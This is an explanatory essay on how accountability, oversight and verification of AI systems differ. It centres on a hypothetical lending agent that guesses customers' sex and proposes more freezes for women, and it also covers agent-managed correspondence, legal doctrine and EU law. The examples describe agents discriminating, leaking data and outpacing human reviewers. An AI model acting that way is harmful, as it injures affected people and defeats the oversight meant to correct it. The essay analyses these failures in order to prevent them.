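# Accountability and oversight of AI systems: how they differ and how to test for each

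## What accountability, oversight, verifiability and verification mean

Accountability and oversight are two ways of keeping power in check, and lawmakers, companies and researchers now apply both to artificial intelligence. Accountability is a relation in which someone who acts must explain and justify their conduct to someone else, who can ask questions, judge the answers and perhaps impose consequences. Oversight means watching and judging conduct with the power to have it changed. Both depend on knowing what happened. Verification means checking a specific claim against evidence, and verifiability means that a given checker is able to do so.

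Accountability began as bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they owned, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books (Bovens, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, 2007). Today rulers answer to citizens instead, and the word is used well beyond government. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability for non-governmental organisations alone. With so many meanings, a company can truthfully call its AI accountable without saying whether anyone may demand an explanation.

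### A lender, an agent and a reviewer

An example adapted from Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, helps distinguish the terms. A finance company uses an AI agent to service its loans. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, with limited human direction at each step. This one reads repayment histories, drafts reminders, and proposes sending accounts it rates as risky to debt collection or freezing them. One employee reviews about 300 of these proposals a day and approves or rejects each one.

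The agent has customers' names and addresses, but nobody told it which customers are women. While writing a reminder in a suitable tone, it infers that the account holder is probably a woman in a small town. A later review of the agent's log shows that, at the same repayment risk, it proposed adverse action more often for the accounts it took to be women's.

The case is hypothetical. Darapaneni and colleagues generated the log and planted the bias in it, so it gives no evidence of how often real lenders have this problem. It is useful because all the facts are known, including those that a customer, a regulator or the reviewer would struggle to find out.

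### Accountability

Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

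Under this definition, the lender would not become accountable by publishing a web page about its responsible use of AI. The page may be accurate, but the lender chose to write it, addressed it to nobody in particular and need not answer questions about it. The page provides information, and possibly transparency, which may help a forum that later wants to ask about the freezes.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because this possibility separates being called to account from a non-committal provision of information. The forum need not impose sanctions, so a regulator that reviews the lender's freezes and approves them has still held the lender to account. The consequence also need not be a fine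 or come from the forum itself. For example, an ombudsman who can only expose bad practice may still lead a parliament to put pressure on a minister.

The definition also separates accountability from control. For Bovens, control covers every power to direct conduct, including orders, laws and financial incentives, and accountability is the one form of control that works through explanation and judgement. Some political scientists instead equate the two, so that an agent is accountable to whoever can control it. For AI, it is more useful to define "control" narrowly, as the direct operational means of constraining or stopping a system. The lender would exercise control in this sense by revoking the agent's permission to freeze accounts, which it could do without explaining anything to anyone.

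In this scheme, accountability comes after the fact, although an actor that expects to account for its conduct can change it beforehand. For example, a lender that expects questions about its freezes has a reason to keep good records of them.

In a large organisation it may be hard to tell who the actor is. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which a decision passes through so many people that an outsider cannot work out who contributed what. A forum can hold the organisation responsible as a body, go to the person at the top, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge individuals on their own contributions. Courts and regulators often choose the organisation because they then don't have to trace each person's part. This also helps a customer whose account has been frozen. The people who chose the model, wrote its instructions, set the reviewer's targets and clicked "approve"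 may all have contributed to the freeze, and she should not have to establish what each of them did before she can complain.

#### Conditions and features

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, start from Bovens's relation and ask what makes it possible. They find three conditions.

- **Recognised authority.** The actor accepts that the forum is entitled to an account, and both accept the standards and procedures. Otherwise any report the actor makes is a favour.
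- **Interrogation.** The actor is open to scrutiny from outside. Someone accountable only to themselves is not accountable.
- **Limitation of power.** The forum can monitor and evaluate how the actor uses the power it has received, which keeps that use from being arbitrary.

In their account, the relation usually arises after a principal delegates a task to an agent, who later answers for how it went. They acknowledge that the principal and the forum can be different parties, but treat them as one for simplicity. The lending case does not fit that simplification well, because the company delegated loan servicing to its staff and software, while the customer with the frozen account delegated nothing. Her claim to an explanation has to come from her contract or the law. Bovens's version fits this case better, since he points out that courts and professional bodies act as forums without being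 anybody's principal.

Novelli and colleagues then break the relation into seven features, each with a question attached. Their example is a bank that answers to a loan applicant for a credit-scoring algorithm built on discriminatory data. The table below fills in the same features for the frozen accounts, once with the customer as forum and once with a regulator. The entries are illustrative, and the legal details would vary by country. In the third row, "agent" is their word for the party that must answer, not the AI agent.

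| Feature | If the customer is the forum | If a regulator is the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Context (what for?) | Servicing her loan | Consumer lending with automated proposals |
| Range (about what?) | The freeze on her account | The pattern of freezes across all accounts, and how the company designed and monitors the agent |
| Agent (who?) | The lender | The lender |
| Forum (to whom?) | The account holder | The financial or data-protection authority |
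| Standard (according to what?) | The loan contract; the ban on sex discrimination | Discrimination and data-protection law; technical standards for accuracy |
| Process (how?) | A complaint and a request for an explanation | An inspection of logs and documents |
| Implications (what follows?) | Reversal of the freeze, perhaps compensation | Approval, a fine, or an order to suspend the agent |

Only one row is the same in both columns. The lender could fully satisfy the regulator with well-kept documents and prompt replies and still give the customer no way to contest her freeze. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) describes the same pattern at the World Bank, which by one well-known assessment is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The Bank's defenders and critics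 can both be right, and they misunderstand each other because neither side names the forum. Anyone who reads that an AI system is accountable should therefore first ask to whom it is accountable.

Lechterman also distinguishes a looser sense of accountability as a virtue, meaning a readiness to welcome scrutiny and correct failures. Calls for AI to be "more accountable" often use this sense. It is reasonable to want this virtue in a lender, but it comes in degrees and depends on the lender's disposition, whereas a complainant could point to the relation in the table.

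#### Explaining and facing the consequences

The two halves of Bovens's definition can also come apart. Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, separate the duty to give an explanation from being held responsible, which may mean blame, compensation, a legal order or punishment. The explaining half on its own goes by the name of answerability. (Novelli and colleagues use that word for the whole relation, a difference worth knowing when reading them.)

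Usually, more people have to explain what happened than have to bear the consequences. After an accident, investigators want evidence from everyone who saw or touched anything. An employee may have to testify in court even though the employer owed the legal duty to the victim and is therefore liable. At the lender, the reviewer can say what the screen showed and why she approved the freeze, and an engineer can say what data the agent had, but the company pays any compensation the customer wins. This split is not a problem as long as someone has to explain and someone has to bear the consequences.

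Porter and colleagues distinguish descriptions, causal explanations and normative explanations. "The agent proposed a freeze" is a description. "It did so because of two missed payments and a woman's name" is a causal explanation. A normative explanation would say why the freeze was right. Explainability software, which estimates how a model's inputs shaped its output, helps with descriptions and can approximate causes, but it cannot supply the justification. That has to come from the people who built the system or chose to use it. Porter and colleagues warn that if this limit is forgotten, people may use the data from such tools to avoid the question of whether the decision was justified.

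A party can also be responsible for harm that nobody can explain well. Under strict liability, a party is liable regardless of fault if it stands in the right relation to the harm, as an employer does to an employee's wrongs. A lender in that position could owe compensation even if nobody fully understands why the agent did what it did. It is more worrying for the customer when a company explains itself at length, in reports and audit trails, but the rules never settle who pays.

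### Oversight

Oversight has no definition as widely shared as Bovens's is for accountability. Its definitions share the idea of someone who watches and judges a system's behavior and can have it changed before, during or after operation. Appointing such a person is easy, but oversight is effective only if that person can prevent or correct the harm in question, which requires information, understanding, authority and time.

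*LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of how developers build AI agents, lists both the *information* and the *authority* a reviewer needs. The information is the relevant evidence, the proposed action and whatever remains uncertain, and the authority is the power to pause, reject or resume the work. Formal authority may not be enough. Darapaneni and colleagues add that overriding the system must not hurt the reviewer's career, as it easily can where managers measure staff by throughput.

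*Understanding* takes more than access to the facts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes effective supervision of an agent as maintaining an adequate mental model of a large and mixed stream of information, often while trying to get one's own work done with the agent. All of this takes *time*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the condition in which agents act faster, and in greater volume, than people can review. Reviewers then begin to trust the output too readily or approve by reflex, and the condition can go unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

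Oversight fails if any one of the four is lacking. The lender's reviewer has formal authority to reject a freeze. If her screen shows the repayment history and the proposal but not the agent's reasoning, she lacks the information to tell that the agent guessed the customer's sex. If she sees the reasoning but does not know that language models make such guesses from names, she may not recognise the problem. One would have to measure whether 300 proposals a day leave her enough time.

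Her effectiveness also depends on the harm in question. She may be quite good at catching a freeze on an account with no missed payments. But she can't see the bias against women in any single proposal, because each freeze may look defensible and the pattern appears only across many accounts. Darapaneni and colleagues set out the usual terms for an overseer's position. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate. The lender put its only overseer in the loop, where the bias is hardest to see.

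Definitions of oversight vary in scope. The narrowest is the review of outputs, which researchers regard as key to overseeing any AI system, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines oversight much more broadly. Its worked example, a system that rates applicants from video, has real-time oversight of individual cases, systemic oversight of shifts in ratings between groups, and compliance oversight that decides whether a reported issue is a fairness issue. By that standard, the lender has one of the three types of oversight.

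Researchers also disagree about how oversight relates to accountability. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026), a study of the instructions that software developers write for coding agents, includes a requirement of human oversight in its definition of accountability. Novelli and colleagues list oversight among the four goals that accountability serves, while Darapaneni and colleagues insist on keeping the two separate. These are differences of definition rather than factual errors, but they mean that a rule requiring "human oversight" will require different things depending on which account its drafters followed.

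The four requirements are plausible, but there is less evidence for them than one might expect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* finds that most work on the subject is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and that research has only begun to look at how people oversee these systems in real settings. The requirements are best treated as a list of ways oversight can fail, since having all four does not guarantee success.

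### Verification and verifiability

Nobody can verify the claim "our lending agent is fair" because it doesn't specify what evidence would show it to be false. Verification needs a more specific claim, such as that the agent proposes adverse action equally often for accounts it takes to be women's and accounts it takes to be men's when repayment risk is equal.

Darapaneni and colleagues run this check on their synthetic log. The agent proposed adverse action on 36.9 per cent of the accounts it had labelled female and 31.2 per cent of those it had labelled male. That gap alone does not refute the claim, because the two groups might differ in risk, so they sort the accounts into ten bands by the risk score the agent saw and compare the groups within each band. An average gap of 6.0 percentage points remains, so the claim is false. Because they planted the bias, the result shows that the method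 can find bias in a log, but not how common such bias is.

Whether a claim is verifiable depends on what evidence exists, who is checking, and what access the checker has, so calling a claim "verifiable" is incomplete without saying by whom. The customer sees only her own freeze, so she could not test the claim however good her statistics. A regulator with the full list of freezes but without the agent's reasoning could not test it either, because the agent's guess about each customer's sex appears only in the reasoning trace. An internal auditor with both the list and the traces could test it in an afternoon. If the company had never stored the traces, nobody could test it.

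Some claims are hard to check even with extensive access. "The agent never uses a customer's sex" is an absence claim, a claim that something does not exist or will not happen. A trace that mentions sex would refute it, but a thousand traces that don't mention sex would not prove it, because a model can use an attribute without mentioning it. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the existing tests for this kind of hidden sensitivity as "probes, not proofs".

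The technical literature makes similar distinctions in slightly different terms. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about an AI system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety. That ability is closer to verifiability than to the act of checking. The paper rightly lists access as a separate capacity, because an outsider can have a sound method but no data to run it on. In an audit, someone other than the people who did the work checks a set of claims and reports the findings. Somebody with authority still has to act on the report before any accounts are unfrozen.

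### What "system" covers

Every definition so far uses the word "system", which authors use in two senses. Reuel and colleagues mean the technology: datasets, code, the model's learned parameters, the infrastructure it runs on and the design of its interface. Novelli and colleagues argue that one cannot assess the technology separately from the organisation around it, including its rules, roles, habits and incentives. In their sense, the lender's system would include the reviewer, her queue of 300 proposals and any target her manager has set.

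The wider sense of "system" better describes how harm happens, since software and office routine together caused the freezes. But it makes duties harder to assign, because an organisation that is part of the system cannot easily be the party that answers for it. It is simplest to use "system" only for the software and to name the organisation separately. An answerable system is then an AI system whose conduct some identified person or organisation must answer for.

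That means the software itself is not accountable, which not everyone accepts. Lechterman reports an argument by Floridi and Sanders that an artificial agent can be accountable without being blameworthy, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Cranefield and Oren propose a research agenda, rather than describe anything in use, on what software agents would need to demand accounts from one another and give them. Porter and colleagues take the opposite view of present machines, which they say lack the capacity to explain. They treat talk of accountable technology as shorthand for techniques that let people explain it. Their view is the practical one for the customer with the frozen account, because deleting the agent would not compensate her and she would still need someone who can be made to reply.

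People may disagree about which organisation that is. If the lender bought the agent from another firm, the seller is the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the lender is the deployer, which uses it in its own operations. The provider knows how the model came to guess people's sex from their names. The deployer decided that one person would review 300 proposals a day. Inspecting only the software could reveal the guessing, but would miss the staffing decision.

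## Whether accountability and oversight can be separated

Accountability and oversight are separate concepts, since calling a system accountable does not imply that someone oversees it, or the reverse. It is also easy to find real institutional arrangements that have one and lack the other. But each works badly alone at some of the tasks people want it to do.

Writers on AI governance draw the boundary between accountability and oversight in at least four places. They disagree less than it seems, because they often use the same word for different things or answer different questions.

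### Whether accountability includes oversight

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi link accountability and oversight most closely, treating oversight as one of four goals that accountability serves. Compliance binds people to ethical and legal standards, and reporting produces the records they need to explain their conduct. Oversight gathers evidence and evaluates that conduct, and enforcement determines the consequences.

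Accountability can exist without oversight, even though oversight is one of its goals. Novelli and colleagues hold that policymakers can pursue these goals separately, and that a regime without one of them is still an accountability regime, although only a "surrogate" for the full version. For example, accountability in international bodies may lack enforcement, because there is often no central government above them to punish anyone. Electoral accountability often has poor reporting, because voters have scarce and unreliable information about the politicians they judge. By the same reasoning, a lender that must answer in court for its AI agent's account freezes is accountable for them even if nobody ever watched the agent.

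Accountability implies that someone can examine the organisation, but not that anyone watches its software. Novelli and colleagues also say that accountability requires a forum that can monitor and evaluate how the actor uses its power. This may seem to make oversight necessary, but the actor here is the lender, whereas rules on AI oversight usually require someone to watch the system, which here is the agent. A court that hears a customer's complaint looks at what the lender did, probably months later and through documents. If the court also studied the agent's log and ordered changes to the software, it would be overseeing the system after the fact, but it could decide the customer's claim without doing either.

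Oversight does not imply accountability either. Someone who can stop the lender's agent has power over it, but this power doesn't oblige the lender to explain anything to her or to anyone else. The same distinction came up in an older debate about government. In *'Accountability'* (2000), the political scientist Mulgan described how the term had spread well beyond its core sense of being called to account for one's actions, including to institutions that control officials by other means. A hard limit on a department's budget, for example, restrains its officials without requiring them to justify what they did, just as a stop button restrains an AI system without requiring anyone to justify what it did.

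Scott (2000), in *Accountability in the Regulatory State*, doubted that it helps to define control as involvement before a decision and accountability as oversight afterwards, because the power to call someone to account already contains some power to control them. He preferred a continuum, with managerial control, the right to take part in a decision beforehand, at one end and control through later review at the other.

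Scott is right that the prospect of hard questions can change how a lender runs its agent. But the power to ask those questions differs from the power to stop the agent, and a person can easily have one without the other. Scott's description of accountability as "oversight afterwards" also shows how unstable the vocabulary is.

### Whether liability is a form of oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, worry that laws and standards require "human oversight" without settling what it means. They use "supervision" as the general term and divide it into control and oversight by timing and level.

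Control is meant to prevent failures before or during a system's operation, through technical constraints or people who handle the system directly. Oversight takes place afterwards, at the level of policy and governance, or both. It is meant to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid them in future. When oversight does prevent a failure, it does so by triggering some form of control.

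In this scheme, a software rule that blocks freezes on accounts without missed payments is control. The employee who approves or rejects each freeze before it takes effect is also exercising control, although most people would call her work human oversight. A monthly review of the agent's log by the lender's managers would be oversight.

Manheim and Homewood then divide oversight by how closely people take part and by what it achieves. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its faults, is active and preventive. An anomaly detector that alerts a person, who then steps in, is passive but preventive. Correcting wrong decisions afterwards, letting people appeal to a human, and making a company liable for harm are remedial. Reports of accidents and near misses can help the company and its competitors avoid a repeat, though they repair nothing by themselves.

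The same activity can count as control or oversight, depending on how managers describe the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. If managers describe the line and the inspector as two separate parts, the inspector provides oversight of the line. If they describe them as one system, the inspector is a human in the loop and so part of its control. Manheim and Homewood say that this decision belongs to management and can affect how people run the system. It also means that a company can relabel control as oversight without changing anyone's job.

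More surprisingly, they list liability regimes as external oversight, alongside government oversight and third-party compliance reviews, but place human accountability outside both oversight and control. In their view, oversight can make accountability possible, but even meaningful oversight doesn't guarantee it.

Under Bovens's definition, liability would count as accountability rather than oversight, because it is a consequence that a forum imposes on an actor. Manheim and Homewood count it as oversight, which makes sense for their purpose. They want to know what reduces failures, and a company that pays for harm has a reason to prevent it. But a governance arrangement should not list liability as a system's oversight measure, because the requirement would then look met even if nobody were monitoring the system.

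### Whether a reviewer's approval shifts responsibility

Darapaneni and colleagues separate accountability from oversight for a different reason. They say that the employee who approved the biased freezes has not taken over responsibility for them. They treat oversight as a control measure that the lender must have in place so that someone can stop, override or ignore the agent. Accountability, in their view, is the lender's own duty, which it keeps no matter how many people approve the agent's actions.

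A reviewer who is blamed for a system's failure, although she had neither the authority nor the information to prevent it, is what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If an organisation could transfer its accountability by appointing a reviewer, it would have an incentive to appoint someone powerless.

To find out who should answer, Darapaneni and colleagues divide an automated decision into four stages.

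- **Prediction.** The owner of the model and the organisation that uses it answer for whether the prediction is accurate and fair.
- **Recommendation.** Whoever runs the planning software and whoever set its objective answer for the grounds of the recommendation.
- **Decision.** Whoever adopted the recommendation answers for whether they really exercised judgement, together with whoever gave them the authority.
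- **Execution.** The organisation answers for whether the system had permission to act and whether anyone can undo the result.

The bias in the lending case entered at the recommendation stage, when the agent used its guess about the customer's sex. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that the lender should fix the problem there instead of relying on the reviewer to catch it one stage later.

The stages can also merge. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a credit score as the decision itself because the lender had adopted the score without adding anything of substance. Darapaneni and colleagues make a similar moral claim, that whoever answers for a recommendation also answers for the decision if a person adopts the recommendation without exercising judgement.

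This view of who should answer is persuasive, but it is not settled law. As they acknowledge, no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that runs an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's work. The reviewer may still have to explain her approvals, even though only her employer answers to the customer.

They go too far in treating the reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed. This is fair if she approved by reflex. But if she looked carefully at an account and approved a defensible freeze, she did what the lender asked of her, and her approval doesn't show whether the design was good or bad.

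### Whether setting an agent's limits in advance discharges a responsibility

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, make the strongest claim that accountability and oversight belong together. They begin by arguing that if a person checks every action of an AI agent, there is little point in having the agent, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may discover a harm too late.

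They propose adding what they call anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, the principal, the person the agent acts for, writes a "normative agenda". It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider, and when it must hand a matter back to a human. Afterwards, the principal reads what the agent did and revises the agenda.

In their example, the head of a research group lets an agent manage her correspondence. The agent declines some meetings, and each refusal looks reasonable because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She can see this only by looking at many refusals together. She can then write student supervision into the agenda.

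Baum and colleagues argue that someone who does this properly is meeting a responsibility, not just doing something that resembles meeting one. Their argument has three premises.

1. Prospective responsibility, which looks ahead to possible harm, is an obligation to guard against the harms that one's activities impose on others. It comes with a role. For example, a driver must guard against collisions.
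2. Anticipatory oversight also rests on roles. The agenda spells out what the principal's roles already commit her to, such as mentoring students and keeping unpublished work confidential.
3. When the activity is running an AI agent, writing and maintaining the agenda is what guarding against the relevant harms consists in. Her role requires nothing further of her.

If all three are true, exercising this kind of oversight is the same as meeting the obligation, so nobody would need to design the oversight first and work out afterwards who is responsible.

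The third premise is the easiest to doubt. The head of the group might also owe her students a warning that software answers her mail, or a way to reach her directly. Baum and colleagues could reply that a good agenda includes such measures. They already count deciding whether to deploy the agent as part of the practice, and they exclude anyone who follows the practice perfunctorily. But the more the agenda has to include, the closer the premise comes to being true by definition. It would then amount to little more than the claim that a person who does everything her role requires in running an agent has done everything her role requires in running it.

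Even if one accepts the argument, it connects oversight only to a duty to prevent harm, not to accountability to a forum. The head of the group could keep an excellent agenda while her students had no way to question her about it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that, besides readable records, the people affected need recognised standing and resources to challenge what the agent did.

#### Answering for harm without fault

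Baum and colleagues call the responsibility that remains after a harm "strict moral answerability". It has three elements.

The principal owes an answer for the refusals, but she may not be to blame for them. She may be able to justify them, for instance because the other commitments really were more urgent. Or she may have an excuse, in which case she concedes that the agenda was faulty but explains why it would be unfair to blame her.

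She owes the answer to particular people, such as the student who missed supervision or a collaborator whose confidential draft the agent sent to the wrong person. They can demand it even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did.

And she owes it whether or not she was at fault. This is the strict element, by analogy with strict liability in law.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to the last element. He holds that a person is answerable only if she had the opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what she was doing. If the agenda was flawless and the agent leaked the draft in a way nobody could have foreseen, the head of the group had no such opportunity. If she reviewed her policies, she would find nothing to change, so it isn't clear what she would be answering for.

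Baum and colleagues take their reply from earlier work by Kiener, a co-author. He accepts that answerability requires an opportunity, but points out that the opportunity can come earlier. Someone who could not foresee a particular leak may still have had the chance to guard against leaks in general. The head of the group had that chance every time she wrote or revised the agenda, so she can be asked to account for how she used it.

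The reply works, but it depends on how broadly one describes the harm. She had a chance to guard against "leaks of confidential drafts", but not against "leaks by this bizarre route". A broad enough description would make her answerable for almost anything her agent does. That may be acceptable if she owes only an explanation, but it would be much harder to accept if she also faced a fine. Baum and colleagues leave liability and compensation as separate questions.

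Because her duty to answer is strict, it also doesn't depend on whether she oversaw the agent. If she never wrote an agenda or never looked at the results, she still has to answer, and she is probably also to blame. So even on the account that ties oversight most closely to responsibility, a person can owe an answer for an agent that nobody oversees.

#### More than one party

If the principal's agenda was sound but the software failed to follow it, the provider must answer for the failure. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that assigning more responsibility to one party leaves less for the others. The principal and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm, and the practical problem is then deciding whom to question first.

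This would be useful in the lending case if the lender had bought its agent from another firm. But Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single human principal and say it would need further work to cover institutions, so it does not directly apply to a finance company.

### Which disagreements are verbal

Suppose two of these writers knew who could watch a system, who could stop it, who had to explain its conduct, and who could impose consequences. If they would then agree about what everyone should do, their dispute is only about words.

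The dispute over whether liability counts as oversight is of this kind. So is the dispute over whether oversight is "part of" accountability, since Novelli and colleagues accept regimes that have one without the other. The same is true of disputes over limits set in advance. If the head of the research group blocks her agent from sending attachments, Baum and colleagues would count the block as part of anticipatory oversight and Manheim and Homewood would call it technical control, but the agent can't send attachments in either case.

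A disagreement over what a word means can still cause trouble once the word appears in a contract or a law. Suppose a hospital's contract requires "human oversight" of a scheduling agent. The supplier could cite a red-teaming exercise before release, which Manheim and Homewood count as oversight, or a carefully written agenda. The hospital may have wanted someone on duty who could stop the agent, and it would do better to write that into the contract.

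Other disagreements would survive any agreement on terms.

- **Whether approval transfers responsibility.** Darapaneni and colleagues say that it doesn't. A court that disagreed could make a reviewer answer for harm that her employer would otherwise have to answer for.
- **Whether anyone must answer for harm that nobody could foresee.** Shoemaker's view implies that sometimes no one does. For Baum and colleagues, someone does whenever the harm falls within what that person's role required them to guard against.
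- **Whether maintaining an agent's limits is all that a principal must do.** If it isn't, a person with an excellent agenda may still have neglected her duty.

Researchers also disagree about what oversight can achieve. Manheim and Homewood argue that some systems act too fast, or are too poorly understood, for any existing method to supervise them meaningfully. Baum and colleagues think anticipatory oversight could in principle fill much of this gap, but they read the record of deployed agents as suggesting that current software doesn't meet the technical requirements. They would postpone deploying any high-risk agent that can't be overseen this way, so their advice for the present is closer to Manheim and Homewood's caution than their theory might suggest.

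### Four combinations

It is easier to settle whether real arrangements can have accountability without oversight, or oversight without accountability, because one clear case of each is enough. The cases below are hypothetical.

| | Someone oversees the system | Nobody oversees the system |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator must answer for it** | A lender's compliance officer checks the agent's freezes for bias every week and can suspend it. Customers and a regulator can demand explanations. | A company's delivery robots drive around at night with nobody watching. The company is strictly liable for any injury, and a court can question it. |
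| **The operator need not answer for it** | A border agency's duty officer watches the software that selects travellers for searches and can switch it off. A secrecy law frees the agency from explaining its searches to outsiders. | Someone downloads a language model and runs it at home to write stories for their own amusement. |

The lender has both accountability and oversight, but either could be inadequate. The compliance officer might use a poor test for bias, and the regulator might never ask.

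The delivery company is accountable without oversight. Because its liability is strict, it can't defend itself by saying that nobody was watching the robots. The court's power to question the company matters because, if a fund paid every victim automatically and nobody questioned the company, the victims would have compensation but no account of what happened. Novelli and colleagues quote one writer who thinks the power to punish alone deserves the name "accountability" more than the duty to inform does. Under Bovens's definition, however, payment without explanation would be at most half of accountability.

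The border agency has oversight without accountability to the people it searches. The duty officer can prevent some wrongful searches, for example by switching the software off when it suddenly selects everyone on a flight. She reports to a superior, so there is some accountability inside the agency, but that doesn't help a traveller who wants to know why the agency searched him. Oversight can also exist without any accountability. Someone who lets an agent trade with his own savings owes nobody an explanation, but he might still ask a friend to watch the agent and shut it down if the losses pass a limit.

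Someone who writes stories at home with an AI model has neither accountability nor oversight, and probably needs neither. Manheim and Homewood note that developers who release a model for anyone to download will generally have no oversight of how others deploy it. They also accept that some uses, such as a text adventure game, may not need supervision, but warn that developers can easily call a product harmless without thinking about what it does.

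A case's place in the table can also change depending on which forum or harm is considered. For example, if the lender had only the reviewer of individual proposals, it would belong in the right-hand column for bias.

### Two duties in European law

European Union law has separate provisions for oversight and accountability. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Article 5(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires accountability from the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.

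| | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 5(2) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems | Processing of personal data, with or without AI |
| Who has the duty | The provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it | The controller |
| What it requires | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, resist over-reliance on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it | The controller must comply with the data-protection principles and be able to demonstrate that it does |
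| When it applies | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Since 25 May 2018 |

According to Baum and colleagues, Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design the system so that oversight is possible, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign that oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. If the lender had bought its agent, the seller would have to build in a way to stop it, and the lender would have to find someone capable of stopping it. Darapaneni and colleagues describe Article 14 less precisely, as a measure that the deployer must implement.

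The Act covers the customer's right to an explanation in Article 86, not in Article 14. A lender could therefore have an excellent stop button and a well-trained person to operate it, but that would not by itself determine what the lender owes a customer whose account it froze.

Article 5(2) of the GDPR, by contrast, requires the controller to be "responsible for, and be able to demonstrate compliance with" principles such as fairness and accuracy, but it doesn't name a forum or require anyone to watch a system. Other parts of the GDPR supply the forum by giving data-protection authorities the power to investigate and impose fines. A lender that never looked at what its agent did would struggle to demonstrate that its freezes were fair. But a lender could meet the duty by analysing its logs, without having anyone approve individual freezes.

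The two articles also cover different systems. Software that controls part of an electricity grid may be high-risk without processing any personal data, in which case only Article 14 would apply. A shop that uses AI to recommend products to customers processes personal data, but its system will usually not be high-risk, so only Article 5(2) would apply.

At present, the difference in timing matters even more. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

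Until then, a European lender must be able to show that its agent handles personal data lawfully, but Article 14 doesn't yet require anyone to make it possible for people to oversee the agent. The GDPR already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. That right helps a customer after a decision about her, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for monitoring the agent.

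Following Baum and colleagues' advice could also change a company's legal duties. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of a provider. Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether writing a detailed agenda for an agent could count as such a modification.

### What each can do alone

Whether accountability and oversight can each work without the other depends on the harm and on what one wants from them.

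Accountability without oversight can compensate victims and prevent some harm. Manheim and Homewood write that mechanisms that act only after a failure give managers an incentive to reduce risks, help the firm avoid repeating the failure, and warn other firms. A failure can warn other firms only if they hear about it, so Manheim and Homewood see a strong case against undisclosed accidents and no-fault settlements wherever a system relies on such mechanisms.

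All of this requires someone to notice the harm. A pedestrian knows that a robot hit her, but a woman whose lender froze her account doesn't know that the lender would have treated a man with the same record differently, so she has no reason to complain. It also helps if the harm is reversible. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment discovered a day later, but a court can't reverse a death. A company with little money may not be much deterred by liability for more than it owns.

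Accountability may be enough without oversight when a harm is visible, someone can repair it, and the responsible party can pay. If the harm is hidden or irreversible, someone also has to watch the system.

Lechterman relays a more general argument that an AI system cannot realistically be accountable to anyone else if it is not accountable to its own designers and operators. Applied to people, the argument is that an operator who doesn't know what its system is doing can hardly explain it to an outsider. This is right about explanations, but the delivery company could still pay for a broken leg without knowing why the robot turned left.

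Oversight without accountability works best when the operator wants to prevent the same harm that everyone else does. The man who trades with his own savings doesn't need a regulator to make him listen to his friend, because any losses would be his own.

The border agency is different because a wrongful search harms the travellers. If the duty officer notices that the software mostly selects people of one ethnic group, she can switch it off. But the agency may like the number of searches it produces and may tell her to leave it on. No traveller can ask what she saw or why nobody acted on it. A lender that saves money by freezing accounts quickly has a similar reason to ignore its compliance officer. In such cases the overseer may have all the information and technical means she needs, but nobody outside the organisation can demand to know how her employer used them.

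## Making claims about an AI system checkable

A customer who can question her lender, or a compliance officer who can stop its agent, still needs evidence of what the agent did. In April 2020, 59 researchers published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report on how AI developers could provide such evidence. Many companies had issued ethical principles by then, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. The researchers urged developers to go beyond such principles and make "verifiable claims", which they defined as falsifiable statements that people can judge as more or less likely to be true using evidence and arguments.

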